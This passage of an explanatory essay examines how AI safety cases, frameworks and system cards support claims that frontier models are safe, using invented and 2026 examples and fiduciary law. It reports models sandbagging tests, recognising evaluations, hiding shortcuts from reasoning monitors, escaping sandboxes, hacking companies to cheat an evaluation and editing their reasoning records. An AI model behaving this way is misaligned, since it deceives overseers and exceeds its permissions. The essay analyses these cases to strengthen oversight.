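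These figures describe confidence in the argument, and the model may be safe even if the argument is bad. Suppose the regulator uses its prior estimate of a 5% chance of danger if the argument fails. The overall chance of danger is then 66% of 5%, or about 3.3%. To bring it below the strict limit of 0.1% used earlier, the regulator would need about 98% confidence in the whole argument, which means about 99.7% in each of the six sub-claims.

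Barrett and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in a small part of a published inability argument about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, including the warrants, so 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. They thought this would be extremely hard to achieve, and a complete safety case has many more components.

Assigning the individual figures is also difficult. Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked 50 copies of an OpenAI model, each playing a different expert, to estimate the chance that defeaters in the cyberattack case would hold up. The estimates ranged from 62% to 73% for seven defeaters and were 19% for the eighth, which was that a model would scheme to get round fine-tuning. The method is easy to repeat, and on 100 earlier questions its forecasts were better calibrated than those from a human forecasting site. But copies of one model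 share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The arithmetic can also give more careful work a lower total. A developer who states a previously hidden assumption makes the argument clearer but adds another uncertain component, which lowers the total. In a survey that Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite, only one of 19 safety case practitioners had a positive opinion of numerical confidence methods. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the totals mean little in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparisons. In the invented case, a larger volunteer trial that raised the third figure from 95% to 99% would lift the total from 34% to only 36%. Fine-tuning that raised the fourth from 70% to 95% would lift it to 47%, so the developer should do the fine-tuning first.

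### What a piece of evidence adds

A reviewer should distinguish between how confident people are after a test and how much the result contributed to that confidence. Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe several measures of this contribution. The simplest, named after the philosopher Ellery Eells, subtracts the probability of the claim before the evidence from its probability afterwards. In the earlier calculation, the regulator began 95% sure that the model was safe, so a developer could truthfully report 95.5% confidence after the weak test, although the test had added only half a percentage point.

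A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising, given the first, unless the claim were true. If *C* is the claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two pieces of evidence, the rule is:

*P*(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / *P*(*C* | *E*₁) = *P*(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

The right-hand side is large when the second result is likely if the claim is true but unlikely otherwise. The sceptical regulator, who started at 50%, was 83% sure that the model was safe after one pass on the better test. A pass on a second, equally good test with unrelated weaknesses would raise that to 96%, while repeating the same exercises would leave it at 83%.

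### A review of a real inability argument

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do this a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, which includes knowing facts about its own circumstances and being able to use them. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both, since the model had passed only two of five stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests.

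In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's argument. Six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They looked for defeaters in every step, independently worked out how the model might cause harm, and assessed the tests. They also wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

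The reviewers found the top claim vague. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant deployment to DeepMind's own staff or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

They also disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed, but they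 do show that ordinary checks can miss a very damaging change.

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted roughly three distinct tests among the eleven. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get prohibited content past a monitoring system.

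The reviewers then graded the evidence on a five-step scale from strong support to evidence against the claim. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the stronger claims that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They did not publish numerical estimates, because the figures would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

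If DeepMind's premise is correct, a model that lacks either ability cannot cause severe harm by scheming, so the safety conclusion holds if either set of tests is right. If each set has a 10% chance of leading to the wrong conclusion, and the errors are independent, the chance that both conclusions are wrong is 1%. But a model could invalidate both sets at once by deliberately doing badly on the tests, which is known as *sandbagging*. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, among many others, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

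The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the argument to make a decision or had published it only as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard that a decision would require. They praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its argument and doubts, and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. Their distinction between narrow and stronger claims applies to the invented case, where the volunteer trial is much better evidence that novices failed these exercises than that novices could not use the model to make a weapon.

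### Arguments written to confirm safety

Critics have long warned that writing a safety case encourages people to look for reasons to believe a system is safe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, which was completed in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left about 40% of the listed hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to make people concentrate on what could go wrong.

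Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has similarly argued that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that assessors may not notice what is missing. She suggests that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe, and the DeepMind reviewers followed that advice.

Clymer and colleagues respond to these criticisms by proposing that outside experts write a risk case to accompany each safety case. A regulator would read both, and could pay the experts so that at least as much work goes into the case against the system. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a reasonable warning about borrowing the name, but they do not show that paying experts to argue against the system would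 be useless. The counter-cases against DeepMind's argument served much the same purpose without a new kind of legal document.

It is hard to establish whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that there is little empirical evidence, partly because serious accidents are rare. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case shows that a bad one can give people false confidence. It is weaker evidence against the method itself, since a team that assumed its aircraft was safe might have done no better with a checklist.

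### Safety throughout a system's life

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the British safety engineering tradition, argue that researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" for AI while neglecting much of the practice behind it. Most AI proposals concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and update it until they retire the system. They judge an aircraft's safety on the decisions they made throughout its development, not only on its test results. Feakins and colleagues warn that without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

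Clymer and colleagues call for continuous monitoring after release, and for regulators to withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates the case, but they say little about the period before the model exists. The DeepMind reviewers argued in their third counter-case that testing a model is not enough without evidence about the organisation developing it, such as whether it controls updates, protects its testing software from tampering and gives anyone the authority to stop a release.

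AI developers cannot follow the aircraft example completely, because they don't know how most of their training decisions will affect a model's behaviour. But some records would still be useful. If the invented developer had removed detailed material on biological weapons from its training data, the model would have had less knowledge of them to hide. Records of the removal would support the claim that the model lacks the ability, and they wouldn't depend on the volunteers or on the model's honesty during tests.

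### Do the decision-makers understand the case?

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that it is becoming unsafe for regulators to assume that people who write a good safety case understand the system. Companies work under time pressure and can use AI to produce a coherent document that nobody there really understands.

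Under one proposal, whoever makes the decision would write a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. It would cover the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its setting and the safety argument. For each, the person would have to show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters.

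The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. This led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the paperwork. They also devised tests for decision-makers but did not try them on anyone, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass would make better decisions. As a test in the fictional case, a director could be asked before approving the release what the volunteer trial would have looked like if the model had been dangerous. A director who understood the trial would realise it might have looked exactly the same.

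### Safety cases or risk reports?

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated that companies were less than 20% likely to produce high-assurance safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts across mental work, if they built it within four years. Such a case might have to show that a company's total risk, over its lifetime, of causing an existential catastrophe such as human extinction was below 0.25%.

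Greenblatt gave two technical reasons. First, the company would probably have to protect its model from theft by the world's most capable governments, which he thought nobody would manage in that time. Second, it would have to rule out scheming. He thought there was about a 15% chance of unusually favourable evidence that would reduce his estimate of that danger to around 3%. Reducing it further to 0.25% would take additional evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 12.

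He also expected companies to continue without a high-assurance case, because producing one would require a pause of many years, which would end their ability to compete. He did not think a relatively responsible company should pause alone, since it could use its position to reduce the danger from others. These are one researcher's judgements, and they concern far more powerful AI and a far stricter limit than the invented case. His prediction about competition assumes that no government imposes the same requirement on everyone.

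In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report would compile the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at the company and discuss the biggest problems with its precautions. He expects that emphasising safety cases would lead companies to write bad ones and make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He also doubts that news of a poor safety case would provoke strong action. A company could still include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it.

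Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence of risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to the version AI researchers have adopted. Their reply addresses his objection to the method in principle, but not his prediction about what companies under commercial pressure will write.

Whether a safety case or a risk report is more useful depends largely on whether anyone can refuse permission to release the model. If a regulator must approve the invented model, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the regulator has reason to refuse because the volunteer trial lacked an expert-assisted third group. If the developer decides for itself, a weak safety case will not stop the release, but admitting in a risk report that the trial might not have detected a dangerous model would at least warn other people.

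## How well supported are developers' safety claims today?

Outsiders checking a safety claim usually have to rely on what the developer chose to publish. Many developers publish a general safety policy, or *safety framework*, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Some also publish a *system card* with test results for each new model, and Anthropic issues *risk reports* that cover more than a single release. Reviewers have found large gaps in these documents. In the summer of 2026, the two companies with the best safety grades admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

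### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. The team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. It based its 65 criteria on standards from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most harm it will accept from each type of risk. A company scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

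Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural when the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion from among the 12 companies would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure them. If a risk threshold is that vague, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence shows that a model is below it. No company scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed.

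These scores measure promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A company could also earn marks for a danger threshold that was far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the study graded.

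The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. No company scored above D+ for "existential safety", which means preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits.

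| Company | Framework score, December 2025 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
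| Magic | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | F | F |

Mistral, a French company that lets people download and modify its models, told the AFP news agency that the index does not suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some indicators do count against companies that release models this way, such as the one on preventing users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, but this reflects a real difference in risk.

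A better reason for caution is that the institute campaigns on the subject it grades. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute also admits it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

### What a passed test can support

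A company's overall grade is little help to a regulator judging a particular safety claim, which depends on how much a passed test proves. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published in April 2025, argued that the frameworks are wrong about this. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it under their own names for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers later drafted the treaty to halt advanced AI training.

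Collman and colleagues' central point is that a test shows the least a model can do. If testers get a model to break into a computer system, it has that ability. If they fail, someone with better prompts, better tools or time to retrain the model may still succeed. Yet several frameworks treat the measured ability as the actual one, so a model that has not triggered a threshold counts as being below it. Collman and colleagues add the words they think companies left out. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models "reaching" a dangerous level of ability, and they change this to models "assessed as" reaching it.

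Collman and colleagues say that none of the frameworks they reviewed adequately accounts for false negatives, such as a dangerous model passing the volunteer trial in the invented case. Without an estimate of how often dangerous models pass, readers cannot tell how strongly a pass supports a safety claim.

Collman and colleagues also object that companies list the dangers they have thought of instead of estimating the total risk. Anthropic's policy promised a compelling case that no threat outside the company's tests carried substantial risk, yet it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand that ability well enough. In their view, a company could justify the omission by arguing that the risk is below some figure, but not by saying that it does not understand the risk. They want every framework to give probabilities for known and unknown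 dangers, before and after safeguards.

Collman and colleagues expect that honest estimates would show continued development to be reckless, because they think artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Their point about tests holds even for someone who thinks the danger is small. Their demand for numbers is harder to meet, because a figure for dangers nobody has thought of can only be a guess, and a company under commercial pressure will tend to guess low. They answer that a published guess at least gives critics something to dispute.

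Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closest to a developer's answer to this question. It supports its assessment of the risk from misaligned models with eight claims, most of them worded as likelihoods, and lists ways the company could be wrong. One claim is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence. It judges that its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones make such misalignment "unlikely", and that experiments with adversarially designed training and a review of the actual training process make it "somewhat unlikely".

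Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Anthropic names one possible shared reason, which is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken at least the assessment of the current models and probably the experience with earlier ones. A regulator who requires 99% confidence also could not tell from the words "very unlikely" whether the claim meets that standard.

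### What developers leave out

A May 2026 paper by Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguishes a test score from the claim that a model is safe enough, and sets out what a reader would need in order to check five common kinds of claim.

| Claim | What a reader needs | What developers typically leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful requests | The requests, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model | The requests, the instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark |
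| Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the earlier version of the model and the evaluation process | The system that scored answers during training, and the evaluation process |
| Outside testers found no added help with weapons above the threshold | The test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| The model resists 99% of attempts to get round its rules | The attempts, the rules and the scoring guide | The attempts and the scoring guide |
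| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, the method and the raters' qualifications | A clear method and independent access |

In most machine learning research, the more important a result is, the more its authors have to disclose. Vishwarupe and colleagues find the reverse in frontier safety and call it an "evidential inversion". An outsider can rerun a standard image-recognition test but cannot trace how a company concluded that its model poses low systemic risk. The paper describes typical gaps but does not count how often each occurs. It cites a 2025 index of developers' transparency in which the average score was 40 out of 100. According to that index, no major developer adequately disclosed whether its test questions had appeared in its training data.

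Even a detailed system card can make comparison difficult. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some alignment tests after publication and added the results from the new versions in an appendix. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes Astra as "significantly safer" than its predecessor in higher-risk scenarios. That may well be true, but being safer than an earlier model does not show that Astra is safe enough, particularly if it can do more damage.

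Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since publishing tests for weapons knowledge could help people who want to build weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Researchers would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. Where that would be dangerous, they would show the material to vetted reviewers in confidence. If they could not do that either, they could describe their results but could not use them to claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

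Under this rule, if the hypothetical developer refused to show anyone its exercises, it could report that its volunteers failed them but could not claim that the model cannot help a novice. However, a conference can enforce the rule only on people who submit papers to it, and companies publish their system cards themselves. A regulator could apply the same rule to every safety claim it receives.

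### One claim from November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one model with two levels of safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not double the pace of its AI research. Doubling is one of the thresholds in the company's safety policy. The worry is that if AI speeds up AI development, people will have less time to notice new dangers.

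Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and disputes the conclusion. Anthropic's best estimate of the acceleration was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic fitted its data 100 times and got 2 or more in 32 of the fits.

Taken at face value, that makes the claim about 68% likely to be true, which would meet the civil standard of proof but probably fall short of clear and convincing evidence. Confidence should probably be lower, because repeated fits show only how uncertain the calculation is, not whether the data are a good measure of research progress.

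Three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results testers can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research. METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Some of the results METR cited, including those on research tasks that represent about a month of academic work, came from Anthropic.

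A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. That estimate concerned a newer internal model, so it does not refute the claim about Mythos 5.2, but it gives the claim little support.

Finally, Anthropic had to judge whether an estimate of 1.88 put the model over the threshold, and it decided that it did not. The day after the release, Anthropic said in an update to its filing to sell shares to the public that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects such an acceleration, and it now expected one from future models. Mowshowitz thinks the released model had already crossed the threshold.

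Anthropic's claim about biology in the same system card relied even more on judgement. Sixteen people worked on a task involving viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 on one involving rare-earth metals. Thirteen of the first group and 14 of the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk.

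Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but asks what score would have changed it. The question is reasonable, because without a pass mark fixed in advance, the developer can interpret almost any result as a pass. The sample was also small. Even if all 32 people count as separate trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 9% by the rule of three.

### Why good results can mislead

Some of the strongest evidence that models are becoming safer comes from tests of whether they try to escape. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

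But Help Net Security also reports that the new model, more often than any other recent Claude model, voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. For example, suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those nine. If its measured rate of misbehaviour is 3.1%, its rate in the tests it does not recognise is 31%. Its rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, would be closer to 31%.

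In the same figures, Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often but escaped almost as rarely, in 3.3% of scenarios, so suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote Bengio and colleagues, who concluded in February 2026 that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

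Testers may also fail at *elicitation*, which means drawing out what a model can do. In Anthropic's biology exercise, teams reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model. With better software, the teams might have produced better plans, so the low feasibility scores are weaker evidence about the model than they seem.

OpenAI dealt with this kind of doubt differently in August 2026. After a few days of tests on the unreleased Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out hacking abilities at the "critical" level of its safety framework. When it released Astra, it described the model as its first to reach that level. A rule that treats "we cannot rule it out" as a positive result is the simplest remedy for weak elicitation, because the developer then bears the consequences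 of an inconclusive test. If Anthropic had applied the same rule to research speed, an estimate that reached 2 in some fits (32 of 100) would have counted as crossing the threshold.

A third problem affects the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, which developers read, often with the help of other AI systems, to catch misbehaviour. On 13 October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

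A developer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have thought the training had worked much better than it had. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. For a regulator, clean reasoning is therefore useful evidence only if the developer can show that training did not teach the model to leave things out.

### The incidents of 2026

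In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The summary had rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "low", while the rest of the card rated it "very low". On 24 July Anthropic repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5 in the card for its next model, Opus 5, and reported no new worrying signs. By the end of the month it had disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. In its system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised the rating back to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

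In a similar incident, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had passed notes to one another for months beforehand. They had also breached a second company, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, including the Hugging Face intrusion, according to a Fortune report that month.

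Neither developer was running its models with the protections that the public versions have. OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled its safeguards during the test, and Anthropic said its models had lacked their usual monitoring and filters. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether those protections work for ordinary users. They are much stronger evidence against alignment claims, because the models had the ability and opportunity to do something forbidden and did it. They also show that a model can be dangerous before release, when the tests for its system card may be unfinished.

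Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, drew a similar conclusion at a briefing in September. He said that, judging from the incidents, the tests companies publish may not have represented the conditions in which they used their models. His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to modify the records of their own reasoning. Chan added that the AI tools investigators used to review those records were very unreliable. In October METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

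The FLI panel finished collecting evidence on 3 June, so its July grades do not reflect these disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored lower if they did, but the list of published incidents is not a safety ranking. Both companies were among the three with the best grades for sharing information, and much of what outsiders know about the intrusions comes from their own accounts. A company that has published no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

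## What is a fiduciary duty, and could an AI developer owe one to the public?

AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, and outsiders often learn of a failed test only because the company reports it. People who depend on lawyers, doctors and trustees have a similar problem, since they cannot easily check those professionals' work. Courts responded by treating such professionals as *fiduciaries*, who hold power over someone else's interests and have a legal duty to use it for that person's benefit or for a stated purpose. The word comes from *fiducia*, Latin for trust, and *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) traces the idea back to Hammurabi's Code, a set of Babylonian laws nearly 4,000 years old.

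### When courts find a fiduciary

*Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) lists four features that the legal scholar Tamar Frankel found in all fiduciary relationships. The fiduciary offers a service that usually takes expertise. To provide it, the fiduciary needs power over the property or affairs of another person, the beneficiary. That power puts the beneficiary at risk, and the beneficiary cannot monitor the fiduciary at a reasonable cost. Trustees, company directors, lawyers and doctors are the standard examples, and some American courts have added mortgage brokers and even friends.

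Power over someone does not by itself create a fiduciary duty. Employers, for example, have a great deal of power over their staff without being their fiduciaries. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, attributes the difference to an *undertaking*, meaning that one party has agreed, openly or by implication, to act in the other's interest, and the other reasonably relies on it. A trustee gives this undertaking by accepting the post. In less familiar relationships, a court has to examine how the two sides behaved.

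### What a fiduciary owes

Lange describes four duties, though some scholars treat good faith as part of loyalty. *Loyalty* requires the fiduciary to put the beneficiary first and avoid conflicts of interest. *Care* requires it to investigate adequately and decide competently. *Good faith* requires it to use its power only for purposes that fit the relationship. *Candour* requires it to volunteer the facts the beneficiary needs, including unfavourable ones.

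If the developer in the invented case owed these duties to the public, loyalty would forbid it to choose exercises because they were likely to give a clean result. Care would probably require it to add the expert-assisted third group, because in Lange's account a fiduciary who fails to find out something relevant that it could have learned is in breach even if the decision turns out well. Good faith would forbid it to narrow its definition of "novice" to get a delayed release approved. Candour would require it to tell the regulator, without being asked, if half the volunteers gave up after ten minutes.

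A contract works differently, because each side bargains for itself and owes what it agreed to. Fiduciary duties are open-ended, and Lange notes that courts typically enforce an undertaking even where the written terms disclaim it. The law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel see less difference between the two, regarding fiduciary duties as the terms the parties would have written themselves if bargaining had been easy.

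The ordinary duty of care in negligence also differs from a fiduciary duty. It binds nearly everyone, but a motorist does not have to put other road users' interests above her own, and a victim can normally sue only after suffering harm. A fiduciary can be disloyal without being careless or hurting anyone. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she personally profits from breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under that conflict.

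Boine takes another example from two privacy scholars. The American retailer Target used shopping data to work out which customers were pregnant. It found that they disliked receiving coupons that revealed this, so it hid the baby coupons among irrelevant ones, for things like wine glasses, to get customers to use them. The scholars consider this legal under American law and not a breach of a duty of care, but a clear breach of any duty of loyalty.

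### How a conflict of interest moves the burden of proof

Fiduciary law also determines who has to prove what in court, depending on whether the fiduciary had a conflict of interest. The rules are clearest in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies. Under its *business judgment rule*, a court presumes that directors with nothing personal to gain were honest and well informed. Shareholders who challenge a decision have to rebut that presumption, and the court will not overrule the directors just because the decision turned out badly.

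Directors who stood on both sides of a deal can face the *entire fairness* standard, which requires them to prove that both the price and the process were fair. Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections* describes this as the most exacting standard and the business judgment rule as the most deferential.

Suppose a company pays $10 million for a warehouse, and the evidence leaves the judge exactly undecided about whether that was a fair price. The directors win if they had no link to the seller, but lose if they secretly owned it. The standard of proof is the same in both cases, since the judge asks what is more likely than not. The conflict of interest changes who bears the burden of proof and what that side has to show.

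Directors can regain the court's deference by giving the decision to people without a conflict of interest. Delaware made this easier in March 2025, and its Supreme Court upheld the new law in February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. According to Cadwalader's *SB 21 Survives* (2026), courts now defer on most deals with a controlling shareholder if either a disinterested board committee or an informed, uncoerced vote of the other shareholders approves them. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals under the statute's text on Counsel Stack. A court can still uphold a deal without the required approvals if it is fair.

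Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* concludes from a later case, *Dodiya v. Franklin*, that the approval protects only boards that were not grossly negligent in their process and that gave shareholders materially accurate information.

A defendant who must prove fairness does not necessarily face a costly remedy. Tesla's 2018 pay package for its chief executive, Elon Musk, had to meet the entire fairness standard, and the trial court cancelled it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. Business Law Today's *Current Month (December 2025)* (2025) explains that the shareholder who sued still had to prove that cancellation was the right remedy. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* reports that cancellation would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and the court awarded $1 in damages.

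### Applying the rule to the invented release

The developer in the invented case has a conflict of interest. By the earlier figures, release was in the company's interest up to an 83% chance of danger, but in the public's interest only up to about 17%. A regulator could follow Delaware's approach and base what it requires of the developer on who made the release decision.

| Who approved the release | Who has to prove what | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
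|---|---|---|
| Executives with no stake in it | The regulator must show that they were uninformed, dishonest or conflicted | The model goes out |
| Executives whose pay depends on it | The developer must show that its testing was sound and that the remaining risk is acceptable | The model stays in |
| An outside panel with no stake, the power to refuse and all the test results | The regulator must show a serious flaw in the panel's process or in what the developer told it | The model goes out |

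The volunteer trial would probably be enough under the first arrangement, because the developer did run a test and consult specialists. It would probably fail under the second, because the developer cannot show that the trial would have caught a dangerous model. The third gives the developer a reason to set up an independent panel, which would relieve it of the burden of proof. But the panel has to be truly independent, because members whom the developer chose and could replace after a refusal would tend to defer to it.

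This method is weak as a rule for AI safety partly because it shifts the burden of proof to the developer without raising the standard. A developer that convinced a judge its model was 60% likely to be safe would meet the civil standard, even though a 40% chance of danger is far above one in six. A legislature would have to set a higher standard separately.

It also makes the burden depend on the conflict of interest rather than the size of the possible harm. A charity that gave its model away would receive deference because it had nothing to gain, yet its model could be just as dangerous. Drug regulators avoid this problem by requiring evidence from every applicant, whatever its motives. A conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust a developer's judgement, but developers without one should still have to test their models.

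### Three premises for a duty to the public

The argument for extending fiduciary duties to AI developers has three premises: the public cannot inspect frontier models, developers have discretion over how safe the public is, and nobody can write rules that foresee every danger. Proponents conclude that developers should owe the same open-ended duties as other powerful experts.

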